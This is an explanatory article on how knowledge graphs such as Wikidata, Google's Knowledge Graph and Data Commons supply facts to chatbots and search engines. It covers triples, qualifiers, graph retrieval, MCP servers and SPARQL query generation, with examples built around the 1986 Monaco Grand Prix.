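# Knowledge graphs as a source of facts for AI chatbots and search engines

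## What is a knowledge graph, and what does it mean to ground an answer in one?

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as labelled links between identified things. One link might join Santiago to Chile under the label "capital of". Software can follow, count and combine these links to answer questions that no single entry answers. In *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) found the phrase in the literature as early as 1972, but its present use dates from 2012, when Google announced the Google Knowledge Graph for its search engine. Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook and others then built their own graphs, which they mostly keep in-house. Other graphs are open to anyone. One of the largest is Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia that began in October 2012 and is maintained by volunteers.

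A chatbot, by contrast, runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. The model can state many facts without looking anything up, but it produces falsehoods just as fluently. This is why people are interested in combining it with a knowledge graph, so that the model handles the language and the graph supplies the facts.

### Triples and identifiers

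The smallest unit of a knowledge graph is the triple, a single fact in the form subject, property, value. The property labels the link between the subject and the value. The value may be another thing in the graph or data such as a date or a number.

Three triples answer the question "Who won the Formula One race held at Circuit de Monaco in 1986?" The first two give the race's location and championship. They come from *Wikidata Search Traces* (Chenene, Rosas-Hinostroza and colleagues, 2026), which uses a February 2026 copy of Wikidata and explains with this race how its test questions are built. The paper's example doesn't include the Monaco winner, but it does include the winner of that season's Belgian Grand Prix, Nigel Mansell. The third triple below follows the same pattern, with the Monaco winner's name taken from *Grand Prix Gold*, a report on the race in the motor-racing magazine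 Autosport.

| Subject | Property | Value | Source of the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 Monaco Grand Prix | location | Circuit de Monaco | Wikidata, in Chenene and colleagues |
| 1986 Monaco Grand Prix | part of | 1986 Formula One World Championship | Wikidata, in Chenene and colleagues |
| 1986 Monaco Grand Prix | winner | Alain Prost | Autosport |

Finding the race takes both of the first two triples. Following "location" backwards from Circuit de Monaco gives every race at the venue, and following "part of" backwards from the championship gives every event of that season. Only one race is in both sets, and its "winner" link leads to Prost. Following one link is a hop, so the question takes two hops, from circuit to race and then from race to driver. The triples along the way form the answer path.

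The table uses names, which can be ambiguous. Santiago may be a city in Chile, Cuba or Spain or, as Hogan and colleagues point out, an indie rock band. If somebody merges a Chilean tourism graph with a Cuban one and both use only the name, the result contains a single Santiago in two countries. Wikidata therefore gives every thing an identifier that starts with Q and every property one that starts with P, as Library Carpentry's *Reference*, a glossary for library staff, explains. Santiago de Chile is Q2887, "founded by" is P112 and Pedro de Valdivia is Q203534, so the fact that Valdivia founded the city is written Q2887, P112, Q203534. Each identifier has readable labels in many languages, which editors can change without affecting the links. For example, when Swaziland became Eswatini, its identifier remained Q1050.

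People ask chatbots about things by name rather than by identifiers such as Q2887, so software first has to match the name in the question to the right entry, which researchers call entity linking. It then queries the graph, usually in SPARQL, the standard query language for knowledge graphs.

### What Wikidata adds to a triple

A triple alone often contains too little information to be true or false. "Chile, president, Michelle Bachelet" was true only from 2006 to 2010 and from 2014 to 2018. Vrandečić and Krötzsch, two of Wikidata's designers, give the population of Rome as another example in *Wikidata* (2014). One Wikipedia article gave 2,651,040, an estimate for 2010 from Istat, Italy's statistics institute, while others gave different numbers. The triple "Rome, population, 2,651,040" leaves out the year, the method and the publisher.

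Wikidata lets contributors attach further property-value pairs, called qualifiers, to a fact, such as "as of 2010" or "method: estimation". Qualifiers can also hold facts that involve more than two parties. For example, the entry for the film *The Iron Lady* can list Meryl Streep as a cast member, with a qualifier that gives her role as Margaret Thatcher.

A reference gives the source of the fact. It is also a list of property-value pairs, because books, databases and websites need different details. Contributors have to add references themselves, since Wikidata does not automatically record provenance (where a fact came from). Vrandečić and Krötzsch counted references in about 23 million of Wikidata's 43 million statements in August 2014.

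Sources also disagree, and Wikidata keeps their contradictory values, which contributors rank. "Preferred" marks the most relevant or current value, "deprecated" marks an erroneous or unverified one, and everything else stays "normal". Wikidata's guidance on ranks uses the example of the old theory that the Earth is the centre of the cosmos. The claim may stay because references can show that scholars once held it, but it is ranked as deprecated, so queries skip it unless somebody asks for it. Wikidata's glossary defines a claim as the property, the value and any qualifiers, and a statement as the claim together with its references and rank.

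A chatbot receives only those of these parts that the software passes on. Chenene and colleagues gave their models a function that returns values with their qualifiers and ranks. By default, it returns only the preferred statements if there are any. A separate function returns the references, so a model that doesn't call it can answer from Wikidata without receiving any sources.

### Linked data

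The idea that separate databases should share identifiers is older than Wikidata. In *The Semantic Web*, an article for *Scientific American*, Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila (2001) proposed a new kind of web content that both computers and people could interpret. The article already relied on triples, in which a document declares that some thing has a property with a certain value (University of Southampton, 2016). Five years later Tim Berners-Lee, who had invented the web, set out four rules for publishing data in *Linked Data* (2006). Publishers should name things with web identifiers, and choose identifiers that people can look up over the ordinary web. Looking one up should return useful information in standard formats, and that information should include links to other identifiers so that the reader can discover more. Wikidata follows these rules. Looking up its identifier for the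 novelist Douglas Adams returns data about him. Many entries also list the identifiers that outside databases use, such as those of MusicBrainz for albums, so software can go from Wikidata to a specialist source that its own publisher maintains. Berners-Lee complained in 2006 about how much data had no links, and twenty years later Chenene and colleagues still find that incompatible data and the cost of upkeep hinder attempts to query many databases as one.

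### What a missing fact means

If the winner triple were missing from the Monaco entry, someone could still have won. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) describes two ways to interpret such a gap. Under the closed-world assumption, a missing triple is false, while under the open-world assumption it is unknown. The review gives the example of a graph with no link from the actor Leonard Nimoy to the film *Star Wars*. On a closed-world reading, Nimoy did not star in the film, and on an open-world reading, he may or may not have.

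An airline can treat its timetable as a closed world, where any flight not listed doesn't exist, because it knows all its flights. RDF, the standard format for publishing triples on the web, assumes an open world, where a missing fact may still be true. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of research on Wikidata's gaps, describes its coverage of topics as noticeably uneven, so the open-world assumption is the only sensible one for Wikidata.

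The open-world assumption makes negative facts hard to express. *From Metadata to Meaning* (2026) describes this problem in a graph built for a biodiversity research programme. The programme's forms allowed researchers to tick "none" for the groups of organisms that a publication had investigated. In the graph, "none" became the absence of a link, which under this assumption means "perhaps some". The conversion had made complete information incomplete, and the builders ran out of time before they found a fix.

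Wikidata has a partial remedy. Contributors may enter "no value", as for the countries that border Australia, or "unknown value", as for the day the American writer Ambrose Bierce died. The second entry still makes clear that Bierce is dead. Vrandečić and Krötzsch warn against handling these two entries like ordinary values, because a query for countries with a common neighbour would then pair Australia with Iceland.

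Counts and claims of uniqueness need the same care. The number of drivers a graph links to a race is a minimum. Chenene and colleagues use a program to check that each set of clues they assemble fits exactly one thing, but they note that this guarantee applies only to their frozen copy of Wikidata, which could be missing another match that exists in the world.

### Answering from memory and answering from a graph

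Training adjusts a language model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts text well. Whatever the model can state about the world is a by-product of that process. Researchers call this knowledge the model's memory, or parametric knowledge, but it has no entries that a user could look up or cite.

When somebody asks who won at Monaco in 1986, a language model gives the reply that its training makes most likely. Many pages link Prost's name with that race, so the likely reply is also the true one. A village football club or a minor eighteenth-century painter may appear on only a handful of pages, too few for the model to learn the right name reliably. It will usually give a plausible name anyway, so errors are more common on obscure subjects. Chenene and colleagues say that a model's memory is least reliable for less prominent entities, and that a model answering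 from memory does not show where its answer came from.

They also needed a measure of obscurity, in order to choose subjects that a model would be less likely to have memorised. Their score is

L = (1 − r_links + r_Q) / 2

where r_links is the subject's percentile rank, from 0 to 1, for the number of links that point to it in Wikidata, and r_Q is its percentile rank for the size of its Q number. Few incoming links and a high number, which usually means a recent entry, push the score up. Subjects under 0.33 count as popular and those at 0.66 or above as rare. It is a rough stand-in, because it measures prominence in Wikidata and not in the text that trained the model.

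In retrieval, software fetches relevant triples and puts them into the prompt, the text that the model receives, next to the user's question. The model then writes its answer with both available. Researchers call this KG-RAG, or more plainly graph retrieval, when the facts come from a knowledge graph. With "1986 Monaco Grand Prix, winner, Alain Prost" in the prompt, the model needs to do little more than copy the name. The question about the obscure painter becomes nearly as easy as the one about Prost, provided that the graph has the triple.

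Lavrinovics, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Hallucinations*, see two advantages in this. An editor can update a fact in the graph, whereas updating the model's memory requires expensive retraining. And if the model uses the triples properly, a reader can trace the answer back to them and check it. They are much more critical of putting the triples in the prompt, because results vary with the prompt's wording, only a limited number of triples fit, and the method doesn't determine whether the model follows the triples or its memory when the two conflict.

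### Curated and extracted graphs

Retrieval passes on whatever the graph contains, so it matters how the triples got there. In a curated graph, people decide what goes in. The 2015 review separates expert-made resources such as UMLS, a medical vocabulary, from collaborative ones such as Wikidata. In both, people are responsible for the entries and can correct them, which is what matters for grounding, but they don't necessarily enter the data by hand. Vrandečić and Krötzsch reported in 2014 that bots, programs that contributors write to automate tasks, made about 90% of Wikidata's edits.

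In an extracted graph, software turns documents into triples. DBpedia and YAGO draw on the structured parts of Wikipedia, such as the fact boxes beside its articles. Free text is harder to extract from, but a language model can now turn a set of reports into a list of triples. Extraction can introduce errors, because the software may misread an accurate document. Lavrinovics and colleagues raise this concern about a fact-checking system in which a language model picks out the facts to check, since models hallucinate in that task as well.

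GPTKB is a more extreme case because its makers used no documents. They prompted a language model for facts about one subject, then about the subjects that came up in the reply, and so on, so GPTKB is in effect the model's memory in graph form. Its entry for the *1986 Monaco Grand Prix* gives the correct location, championship, winner, date and distance of 78 laps. But it lists Ayrton Senna in pole position, which Prost took, and in second place, where Keke Rosberg finished. It also lists Michele Alboreto third, though his turbocharger failed after 38 laps. One entry is a tiny sample, but the mistakes are in the sort of detail that fewer pages repeat.

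### Grounded answers and correct answers

Grounding an answer means basing it on facts from an outside source instead of on the model's memory alone. A grounded answer matches the facts that the software supplied, so it can be wrong if those facts are wrong. For example, a chatbot that consults GPTKB and names Senna as the pole-sitter gives a grounded but wrong answer. A chatbot with no graph can correctly name Prost as the winner, but the reader has nothing to check that answer against.

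Lavrinovics and colleagues say that knowledge graphs are useful on the assumption that their triples are factually correct with respect to the user's question. The question matters because Istat's 2010 estimate of Rome's population may be accurate for that year, but a chatbot that gives it as the population today will be wrong. The date qualifier would prevent this error if the software passed it on.

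Wikidata does not promise that its contents are true. Course slides from UMBC, a university in Maryland, quote a design requirement that Wikibase, the software that runs Wikidata, "will not be about the truth, but about statements and their references". In the slides' example, Wikidata records that, according to Wikipedia, Douglas Adams had a residence in London until a certain date, not simply that he lived there. A chatbot that shortens this to "Douglas Adams lived in London" may well be right, but it omits the date and the source, which a reader would need to check the claim.

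## Which chatbots and search engines use knowledge graphs?

### Panels and spoken answers

Most people first saw facts from a knowledge graph in Google's search engine. Google explained in its 2012 launch post, *Introducing the Knowledge Graph*, that search had until then essentially matched the words of a query to words on pages. The query "taj mahal" was ambiguous because it could mean the monument or a Grammy-winning musician. Once each had its own entry, Google could let users choose the one they meant and show a summary of key facts about it, which became known as a knowledge panel.

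At launch, Google's Knowledge Graph held more than 500 million things and 3.5 billion facts about them. Google named three public sources: Wikipedia, the CIA World Factbook and Freebase, a collaborative database that Google owned and later closed. It said it had also expanded the graph far beyond these, partly with "what we find out on the web". To decide which facts to show, Google studied what people had asked about each thing. People who looked up Charles Dickens wanted a list of his books, while people who looked up the architect Frank Lloyd Wright wanted his buildings. The facts shown about Tom Cruise answered 37 percent of the next queries people typed about him. The fact panels in search results therefore served common questions about well-known subjects best, and language models today can most often answer those same questions without an outside source.

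Voice assistants needed structured facts even more, because they read out one answer instead of showing a page of links. Apple's Siri, which came with the iPhone 4S in 2011, sent many factual questions to Wolfram Alpha, an answer engine that computes its replies from curated data. Amazon bought Evi, a British company that answered questions from its own database of facts, and used its technology in Alexa, released in 2014. If these early systems matched a question to the right entry, they gave the user the stored value, without using a language model of today's kind.

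### Google's AI answers

In 2023 Google began an experiment called Search Generative Experience, which put answers written by a language model above its search results. In a notice reproduced in Search Engine Land's *Google Search Generative Experience adds About this result feature*, Google told users that each answer was "supported by info from across the web and Google's Knowledge Graph".

The experiment grew into AI Overviews, which more than a billion people used by March 2025. *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), which Google published that month, states that a customised version of its Gemini model "works in tandem with" its ranking systems and the Knowledge Graph, but does not explain how Google uses the graph. Google might use it to recognise that a query is about the monument and not the musician, to check a date that the model has written, or to put triples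 into the model's prompt. Only the last of these is graph retrieval. Google is much more specific about web pages. It designed AI Overviews to show only information that high-quality web results support, and the overviews link to those pages.

The same document also describes AI Mode, a separate tab where people can ask longer questions and follow them up. AI Mode runs several related searches at once, a technique Google calls query fan-out. It draws on the web and on Google's own data, including "facts from our Knowledge Graph" and shopping data. Google says part of the training used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and the training program adjusts its weights towards those that earn a higher reward. Google rewarded statements that were more likely to be accurate and that the retrieved material supported. It says this training also encourages the model to fetch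 additional facts from sources like the Knowledge Graph and add them to its claims.

Google clearly states in the document that AI Mode fetches facts from a knowledge graph, but it provides no figures. It doesn't give the share of answers that use the graph or compare answers written with and without it. A reader of an AI Mode answer can't tell from the document whether a given date came from the graph, a web page or the model's memory.

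The statement is also getting old, since it described an experiment that ran on a custom version of Gemini 2.0. The May 2025 revision, Google's *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search*, kept the passages about the graph when AI Mode became a regular part of Search. Google has replaced the underlying model several times since then. PPC Land's *AI Mode*, a trade-press account, traces the changes through Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which became the default in May 2026. Google may have trained the newer models in the same way, but a 2025 document can't show that.

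In May, Google (2026) announced a newer guide for website owners. Google explains there that its AI features retrieve relevant, up-to-date pages from the Search index, and that the model then writes a response from the information in them. Google calls this grounding. The guide doesn't mention the Knowledge Graph, but this doesn't show that Google has stopped using it, because the guide is for people who want their pages to appear in AI answers, and they can't edit the graph directly. The guide does cover the product lists and business details that they can send to Google, which Google says can help products and services appear in its AI responses.

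Outsiders have tested AI Mode to learn more about how it works. *AI Mode*, a video by the search-marketing firm Dejan, describes the product as the Gemini model with five kinds of tool: Google Search, a calculator, a place to run Python code, the current time and the user's location. The firm infers that AI Mode turns a question into several background searches. Dejan lists no separate tool for the Knowledge Graph, but this is compatible with Google's account, since the search tool could return facts from the graph. Tests from outside can't settle whether it does.

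AI Mode uses other structured data too. Campus Technology's *Google Reimagines Search with AI Mode* (2025) reports that its shopping answers combine Gemini with the Shopping Graph, Google's database of products. Google's May 2025 revision puts the shopping data at over 50 billion products. Google's *AI in Search* describes interactive charts that use the company's real-time sports information to compare, for example, the home advantage of two baseball teams. Such a chart needs numbers that software can look up and calculate with, and a few articles about the teams would be a poor source of them.

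AI-generated text has appeared where Google users once found text from Wikipedia or the Knowledge Graph. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Generative Experience Gains "Supportive" Links In About This Result* reported in October 2023 that Google would show AI-written descriptions of some websites for which neither source had an overview. Its later article *Google Knowledge Panel AI Overview With Reference Links* showed an AI-written overview, with its own references, inside a knowledge panel, so readers can't assume that every sentence in a panel is a stored fact.

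Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Search* explains how developers who build products on Gemini can give the model a search tool, using a question about the next total solar eclipse in the United States as an example. Developers can exclude websites from the results, so the tool evidently uses web pages, though it may also return other kinds of information.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and connections that users add

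Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook have their own knowledge graphs, but that doesn't show that their chatbots use them. When Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, it described a system that gave the model Bing's web results and the ready-made answers Bing already displayed, such as weather forecasts. Some of those answers may have come from Microsoft's graph, so the chatbot may have received graph facts indirectly. This is an inference from a design that is nearly four years old.

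OpenAI announced ChatGPT search in October 2024, saying that it used outside search providers and that news and data companies supplied current information on subjects like weather, share prices and sport. A feed of share prices is structured data, and an answer taken from it is grounded. But each feed covers one subject, and the announcement did not describe a general graph of people, places and works that the model could search.

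Users of ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude can add a knowledge graph themselves, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic that lets chatbots call outside tools and databases. De Dauw's *Use Wikidata and Wikibase with AI* describes a free, open-source MCP server (a program that provides such tools) made by the consultancy Professional Wiki. In the demonstration, a user asks for the oldest libraries in Belgium. The model identifies the relevant Wikidata properties, writes a SPARQL query, runs it and shows the result. The user has to run the server or pay someone to host it.

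The same chatbot can therefore look up facts in Wikidata for a person who has set up this server but not for someone who hasn't. Whether ChatGPT uses a knowledge graph depends on what the user has connected and on whether the model calls the tool for a given question.

### Facts that websites mark up for machines

Website owners can also publish facts in a form that search engines can read. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched schema.org in 2011 as a shared vocabulary for this purpose. Alongside its visible text, a page about a Grand Prix can contain a block of code that gives the race's name, date and location under standard labels. Each labelled fact is in effect a triple, so a search engine doesn't need to extract the date from a sentence.

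Google's documentation, updated in June 2026, says that Google uses such structured data to understand the content of pages, and that markup can lead to richer search results. It is less clear whether markup also affects AI answers. Consultants now offer "answer engine optimisation" and "generative engine optimisation", promising to make companies more visible in AI answers, and they often recommend adding markup.

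Google's advice to site owners gives structured data a modest role in AI search. In May 2025, Google (2025) published tips for doing well in its AI search features, including making sure that structured data matches the visible content, according to Search Engine Land's *Google shares 8 ways to be successful with AI Search experiences*. The 2026 guide lists "overfocusing on structured data" among the things site owners can ignore. Google says in the guide that generative AI search doesn't require structured data and that there is no special schema.org markup to add. It still recommends ordinary markup because of the richer results.

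Schema.org markup can be optional and still have an effect. In the same list, Google says outright that Search doesn't use llms.txt, a file that some sites publish to guide language models, but it doesn't say this about schema.org markup. Google's position therefore leaves open whether its AI features ignore the markup or benefit from it when it is present. Someone could test this by publishing pairs of pages that differ only in their markup and counting how often AI answers cite each one. The pages in each pair would need to be equally old, equally well linked and equally prominent in the ordinary results, since Google's AI features rely on the same ranking systems.

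For grounding, schema.org markup also differs from a curated graph because the page's owner writes it, often to attract visitors, and nobody else has to approve it. It is therefore only as reliable as the website it appears on.

### Data Commons

Google also runs an open knowledge graph called Data Commons, which it started in 2018. Data Commons collects public statistics from bodies such as the US Census Bureau and the World Bank and links them to shared identifiers for places, dates and measures. Someone comparing unemployment in two counties can then query one source instead of reconciling two spreadsheets.

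In September 2024 Google released DataGemma, a pair of open models designed to work with Data Commons. One writes a query next to each statistic in its draft answer, so that software can look up the official figure and compare it with the model's number. The other retrieves the relevant tables before a language model writes the answer. An MCP server released in September 2025 lets other AI systems search Data Commons too.

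Statistics are a sensible choice because a language model may have been trained on hundreds of pages that give a county's unemployment rate, each for a different month, and it can't reliably tell which month's figure it is reproducing. Data Commons keeps the date and publisher with each number. But its range is narrow, and it has little information on who won a race or wrote a novel.

### The Wikidata Embedding Project

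Wikidata is the main open knowledge graph for general facts. On 1 October 2025 Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association that develops Wikidata's software, launched the Wikidata Embedding Project. Its *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025) claimed that developers could now use Wikidata directly in generative AI for the first time. This is slightly overstated, because anyone who could write queries in the SPARQL language could already connect a model to Wikidata. The project added a way to find entries by meaning, without knowing SPARQL or the exact name.

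It does this with embeddings, also called vectors, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Software can then compare a question's vector with those of Wikidata's entries and return the closest ones.

Wikidata's *Vector Database* describes how the project's developers turn an entry into text before embedding it. The text starts with the label, description and any alternative names, followed by the statements. For Douglas Adams, it begins "Douglas Adams, English science fiction writer and humorist (1952–2001)", continues with variants of the name such as DNA, and then lists occupations, notable works, date of birth and other details. It includes qualifiers, such as the start year 1979 for the occupation "novelist", but not references. If an entry is too long for the embedding model, the developers divide its statements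 among several texts and repeat the label, description, alternative names and type in each one.

Properties get the same treatment, plus a second text with examples of their use. The examples for "award received" include Luxembourg receiving the Charlemagne Prize. The second text helps a search find the right property when the user's wording doesn't resemble the property's label.

Searching by meaning works well for exploring a topic but is less reliable for exact names and rare terms, which ordinary keyword search handles well. The project therefore uses hybrid search, which runs both searches and merges the results, favouring entries that rank highly in both. Developers can also have a second model re-order the results, though this makes the search somewhat slower.

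The search returns identifiers and scores rather than answers, and the developers describe the results as starting points for further investigation. To find out when Adams was born, an application has to take the identifier Q42 and fetch the current statements from Wikidata. According to heise online's *Wikidata, world's largest structured knowledge DB, offers MCP access*, the operators recommended at the launch using vector search to find the right entries and then the graph to get the facts.

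Wikimedia Deutschland advertised the project as "always up to date", but its vectors come from a copy of Wikidata made in September 2024. An application that follows the recommended steps will still give current facts, because it reads them from the live graph. It may miss entries added after the copy was made, since they have no vectors and only the keyword search can find them.

Coverage is the larger gap. The database has vectors only for the about 30 million entries connected to at least one Wikipedia article. Wikidata had about 119 million entries when the database launched, so roughly three quarters are missing. Some of the missing entries are of little interest to chatbot users. But a model's memory is weakest on people and places that have no Wikipedia article in any language, so the project currently leaves out many of the entries for which a graph could help most.

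Wikimedia Deutschland has added languages more slowly than it planned. The database launched with English, French and Arabic, and the association promised Spanish and Mandarin by the end of 2025. German followed in February 2026, but in mid-2026 the notes that accompany the project's code, Wikimedia Deutschland's *WikidataSearch*, still listed only those four languages. The software translates a question in any other language into English and then searches all four collections. According to IBM's *Making open knowledge Gen-AI-ready*, from August 2026, the team is still adding languages and testing larger datasets. IBM owns DataStax, whose database stores the vectors, so this is a partner's account.

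The developers still label the database an alpha release, an early version they expect to change. By default it accepts 30 requests a minute from each application, enough for a researcher or a small tool but far too few for a chatbot with millions of users. A large company could instead download the vectors, which have been free since March 2026, and Wikidata's contents, which have always been free.

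### Wikidata's own MCP server

Alongside the vectors, the project offers an MCP server, so that a chatbot can use Wikidata without custom programming. Philippe Saadé, who manages AI projects at Wikimedia Deutschland, explains in *Wikidata MCP* (2025) that the project offers the server because language models tend to invent identifiers and make wrong assumptions about how Wikidata is organised. A model that writes a query from memory may use a Q number that belongs to something else, and the query will still run without an error. The server lets the model look up the identifiers first. The developers describe its six tools in Wikidata's *MCP*.

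| Tool | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Search items | Entries that match a phrase, found by hybrid search |
| Search properties | Properties that match a phrase, found in the same way |
| Get statements | An entry's facts as plain triples, without qualifiers, deprecated values or references |
| Get statement values | The values of one property, with qualifiers, deprecated values and references |
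| Get instance and subclass hierarchy | The classes that an entry belongs to, and the broader classes above them |
| Execute SPARQL | The first rows of a query's result, ten by default, or an error message |

The third and fourth tools return facts and their context separately. A model that retrieves only Chile's statements gets its presidents without dates or sources, and has to make another call for that property to get them. This keeps the first reply short, which is useful because country entries are very long, but it leaves the model to choose whether to retrieve the dates and sources.

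In January 2026 the developers merged the server's keyword and vector searches, and in February they rewrote its tool descriptions so that models would explore the graph before writing a query. In May they released a version for other databases that run on Wikidata's software. As with De Dauw's server, a user or developer has to add this server to the chatbot.

### How well connected is Wikidata?

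A year after the launch, Chenene and colleagues wrote that Wikidata and the wider semantic web "remain poorly integrated" in conversational search. They say this in their paper's introduction without surveying any products, and they have an interest in the claim because the paper presents their own software for searching Wikidata with a language model. Still, the limits of the open routes support their view. The vector database is an early release that covers a quarter of the entries, and the MCP servers are useful only to people who know about them and can install them.

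The judgement applies less well to knowledge graphs in general, because Google has documented that AI Mode takes facts from its own graph. Some of those facts may have originated in Wikidata. Google's 2012 list of sources couldn't include Wikidata, which only opened that October, but Google offered Freebase's data to Wikidata when it closed Freebase. If Wikidata's facts do reach Google's users this way, they arrive without a link to the statement or its references. That would still be poor integration by the standard of Chenene and colleagues, who value Wikidata for its explicit, sourced statements.

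They also write that a language model answers mostly from what it memorised in training. That describes a chatbot with no tools, but it describes AI Overviews and AI Mode poorly, because they search before they write. In those products, Wikidata competes with web pages rather than with the model's memory. Web pages have a great advantage because the model can read them as they are. To get a fact out of Wikidata, the software has to identify the right entry, the right property and the direction of the link between them, which Chenene and colleagues consider difficult in itself.

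## How does a question become a lookup in a graph?

The question "Who won the Formula One race held at Circuit de Monaco in 1986?" contains a venue, a sport and a year. Wikidata stores the answer under numbered identifiers, two links away from the venue. The first link points from the race to the circuit, so a lookup that starts at the circuit must follow it backwards. A language model can get from the question to the answer by writing a query. Alternatively, a search engine can find entries that resemble the question, a program can copy the facts around an entry into the prompt, or the model can explore the graph one call at a time. Working systems often combine these methods.

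### Matching names to entries

Most systems begin with entity linking. They look up entries whose name or alias resembles a phrase in the question, then use the rest of the question to choose among them. "Monaco" could mean the country, the circuit or the football club, but "Circuit de Monaco" almost certainly means the circuit. The year is harder to link because Wikidata connects the race to an entry for the 1986 Formula One World Championship, which isn't named in the question.

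In *GRASP*, Walter and Bast (2025) describe two indexes they built at the University of Freiburg to help turn questions into lookups. The index for entries covers 85 million Wikidata items and matches keywords. A search for "Albert E" ranks Albert Einstein above Albert Finney because Einstein matches both the word and the initial. Carlos Alberto comes last. The index for properties compares meanings, so that "won" in a question about a race can match the label "winner". This index is far smaller, because Wikidata has only about 12,000 properties.

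An entry whose name closely matches the search can still be the wrong one. A search for "Pulp Fiction" finds both the 1994 film and an entry for pulp fiction in general. *GRISP* (Walter and Bast, 2026) presents a later system in which a small language model receives the ten best candidates together and either picks one or rejects them all.

### Writing a query

Once the software has the identifiers, the Monaco question fits in a short SPARQL query:

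```
SELECT ?winner ?winnerLabel WHERE {
  ?race wdt:P276 wd:Q171400 .
  ?race wdt:P361 wd:Q69614 .
  ?race wdt:P1346 ?winner .
  ?winner wdt:P31 wd:Q5 .
  SERVICE wikibase:label { bd:serviceParam wikibase:language "en" . }
}
```

The SELECT line names what the query should return, and anything that starts with a question mark is a variable, as WDQS Tutorial's *Introduction to Wikidata* explains. The prefix "wd:" marks an entry, and "wdt:" marks a property that leads straight to its value, without qualifiers or references. The next line finds entries whose location (P276) is Circuit de Monaco (Q171400). The line after it keeps only those that are part of (P361) the 1986 championship (Q69614). Both lines use the variable ?race, so an entry must satisfy both. The query then follows the "winner" link (P1346) and requires the winner to be an instance of (P31) human (Q5). The last line gets the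 winner's English name from Wikidata's query service, since the result would otherwise be a bare Q number.

The circuit's identifier comes from WikiDP's *2014 Monaco Grand Prix* and the season's from WikiDP's *1986 Australian Grand Prix*, which are copies of Wikidata's entries for those races. The query needs the "human" line because a race's entry can list more than one winner. The Australian entry lists two, and since only one driver can win a race, the other is probably the team. A human reader knows from the word "who" to leave the team out.

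Chenene and colleagues write the same logic with sets. For a property p and a set of things S,

R_p(S) = {x : the graph contains the triple (x, p, y) for some y in S}

R_p(S) is the set of everything that property p links to a member of S. The race in the question is then the overlap of two such sets:

T = R_location({Circuit de Monaco}) ∩ R_part of({1986 championship})

The more things a clue matches, the vaguer it is. In one graph, 149 things are street circuits and 16,593 belong to the sport of auto racing.

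Most mistakes in such a query produce a wrong answer or an empty one, with no error message. If the model writes Q69969 for the season, the query runs but returns Nico Rosberg, because that number belongs to the 2014 championship. If the model reverses the first condition, the query looks for the circuit's location and finds no races. A wrong property can even go unnoticed. Prost also took pole position and set the fastest lap at Monaco in 1986, so a query for either would still return his name.

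Language models often make these mistakes when they write from memory. *Reducing Hallucinations in Language Model-based SPARQL Query Generation Using Post-Generation Memory Retrieval* (2025) points out that the digits in a Wikidata identifier are arbitrary, so a model can't work out from them what the identifier stands for. In an experiment in *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* (2025), researchers asked models to query an imaginary graph and supplied its identifiers in the prompt. Some models wrote the real Wikidata identifiers anyway, evidently because they had memorised them. *CypherBench* (2024), which tested models on a different query language, lists reversed links and wrong entries among the frequent errors of both a large and a small model.

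Queries are even harder to write when the question involves time. Walter and Bast give the example of asking who was governor of Ohio at the end of 2011. Wikidata has a single entry for the office and attaches the dates of each term as qualifiers to the holder's "position held" statement. The query therefore has to find a term that began by the last day of 2011 and either ended later or has no end date. A model without tools will almost certainly make up the identifier for the office, and it may leave out the case where the governor is still in office.

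### Names first, identifiers later

One remedy is to let the model write names and have software replace them with ID numbers afterwards. WikiSP, a 2023 system from Stanford, did this for properties and used a separate program to link entries. This prevents invented numbers, but the model can still choose the wrong property. Bayer's *"LLMs Know More, Hallucinate Less" with Wikidata* describes an example in which WikiSP confused a film's "filming location" with its "narrative location".

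GRISP, the later Freiburg system, extends the idea to the whole query. For the Monaco question, its model would first write a skeleton query with all the names, such as "location" and "Circuit de Monaco", in plain words. The software then replaces the names with graph identifiers one by one, using each choice to narrow the next. After choosing Q171400 for the circuit, it looks up which properties point to that entry and searches for "location" only among those. If no candidate fits, it goes back and tries another entry. Finally, it runs the completed queries and accepts the first one that returns a result.

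That final check is weak because a wrong query can also return something. For example, a query that lists British monarchs but leaves out Elizabeth II would pass. Walter and Bast measure answers with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how much of an answer is right with how much of the right answer it contains. On QALD-10, a set of real questions with queries written by experts, 46% of the queries that GRISP returned scored zero.

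Most of the errors came from the skeletons. On QALD-10, GRISP scored 0.40 with its own skeletons and 0.87 when the researchers supplied correct ones. On easier questions drawn from web searches, the scores were 0.85 and 0.98. So once software looks up the identifiers, the remaining difficulty is mostly working out which conditions the question implies and how they connect.

### Learning from real queries

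A model can learn how to structure queries from examples, but researchers had few realistic ones for Wikidata. Large collections relied on templates, and collections of real questions held only a few hundred or a few thousand. *The Wikidata Query Logs Dataset* (Walter and Bast, 2026) draws on the logs of Wikidata's public query service. The logs from June 2017 to March 2018 hold about 3.5 million queries that an earlier study had classified as written by people, and roughly 860,000 of these are distinct. To protect users, the publishers of the logs had replaced long pieces of text with placeholders such as "string1" and renamed the variables, so many of the queries no longer returned anything.

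Walter and Bast had a language model agent repair each query, run it against current Wikidata and write one to three questions that the query answers. Processing each query took about 30 seconds. After five months and about 450,000 queries, they had 335,450 working question-query pairs, over eleven times as many as the largest earlier dataset of this kind.

Training GRISP on about 83,000 pairs from an early release of the log dataset, rather than on all the older datasets together, helped most on hard questions. F1 rose from 0.04 to 0.29 on SPINACH, a test set from a forum where people ask Wikidata experts for queries, and from 0.32 to 0.50 on QALD-10. On SimpleQuestions, where one triple answers every question, F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.41.

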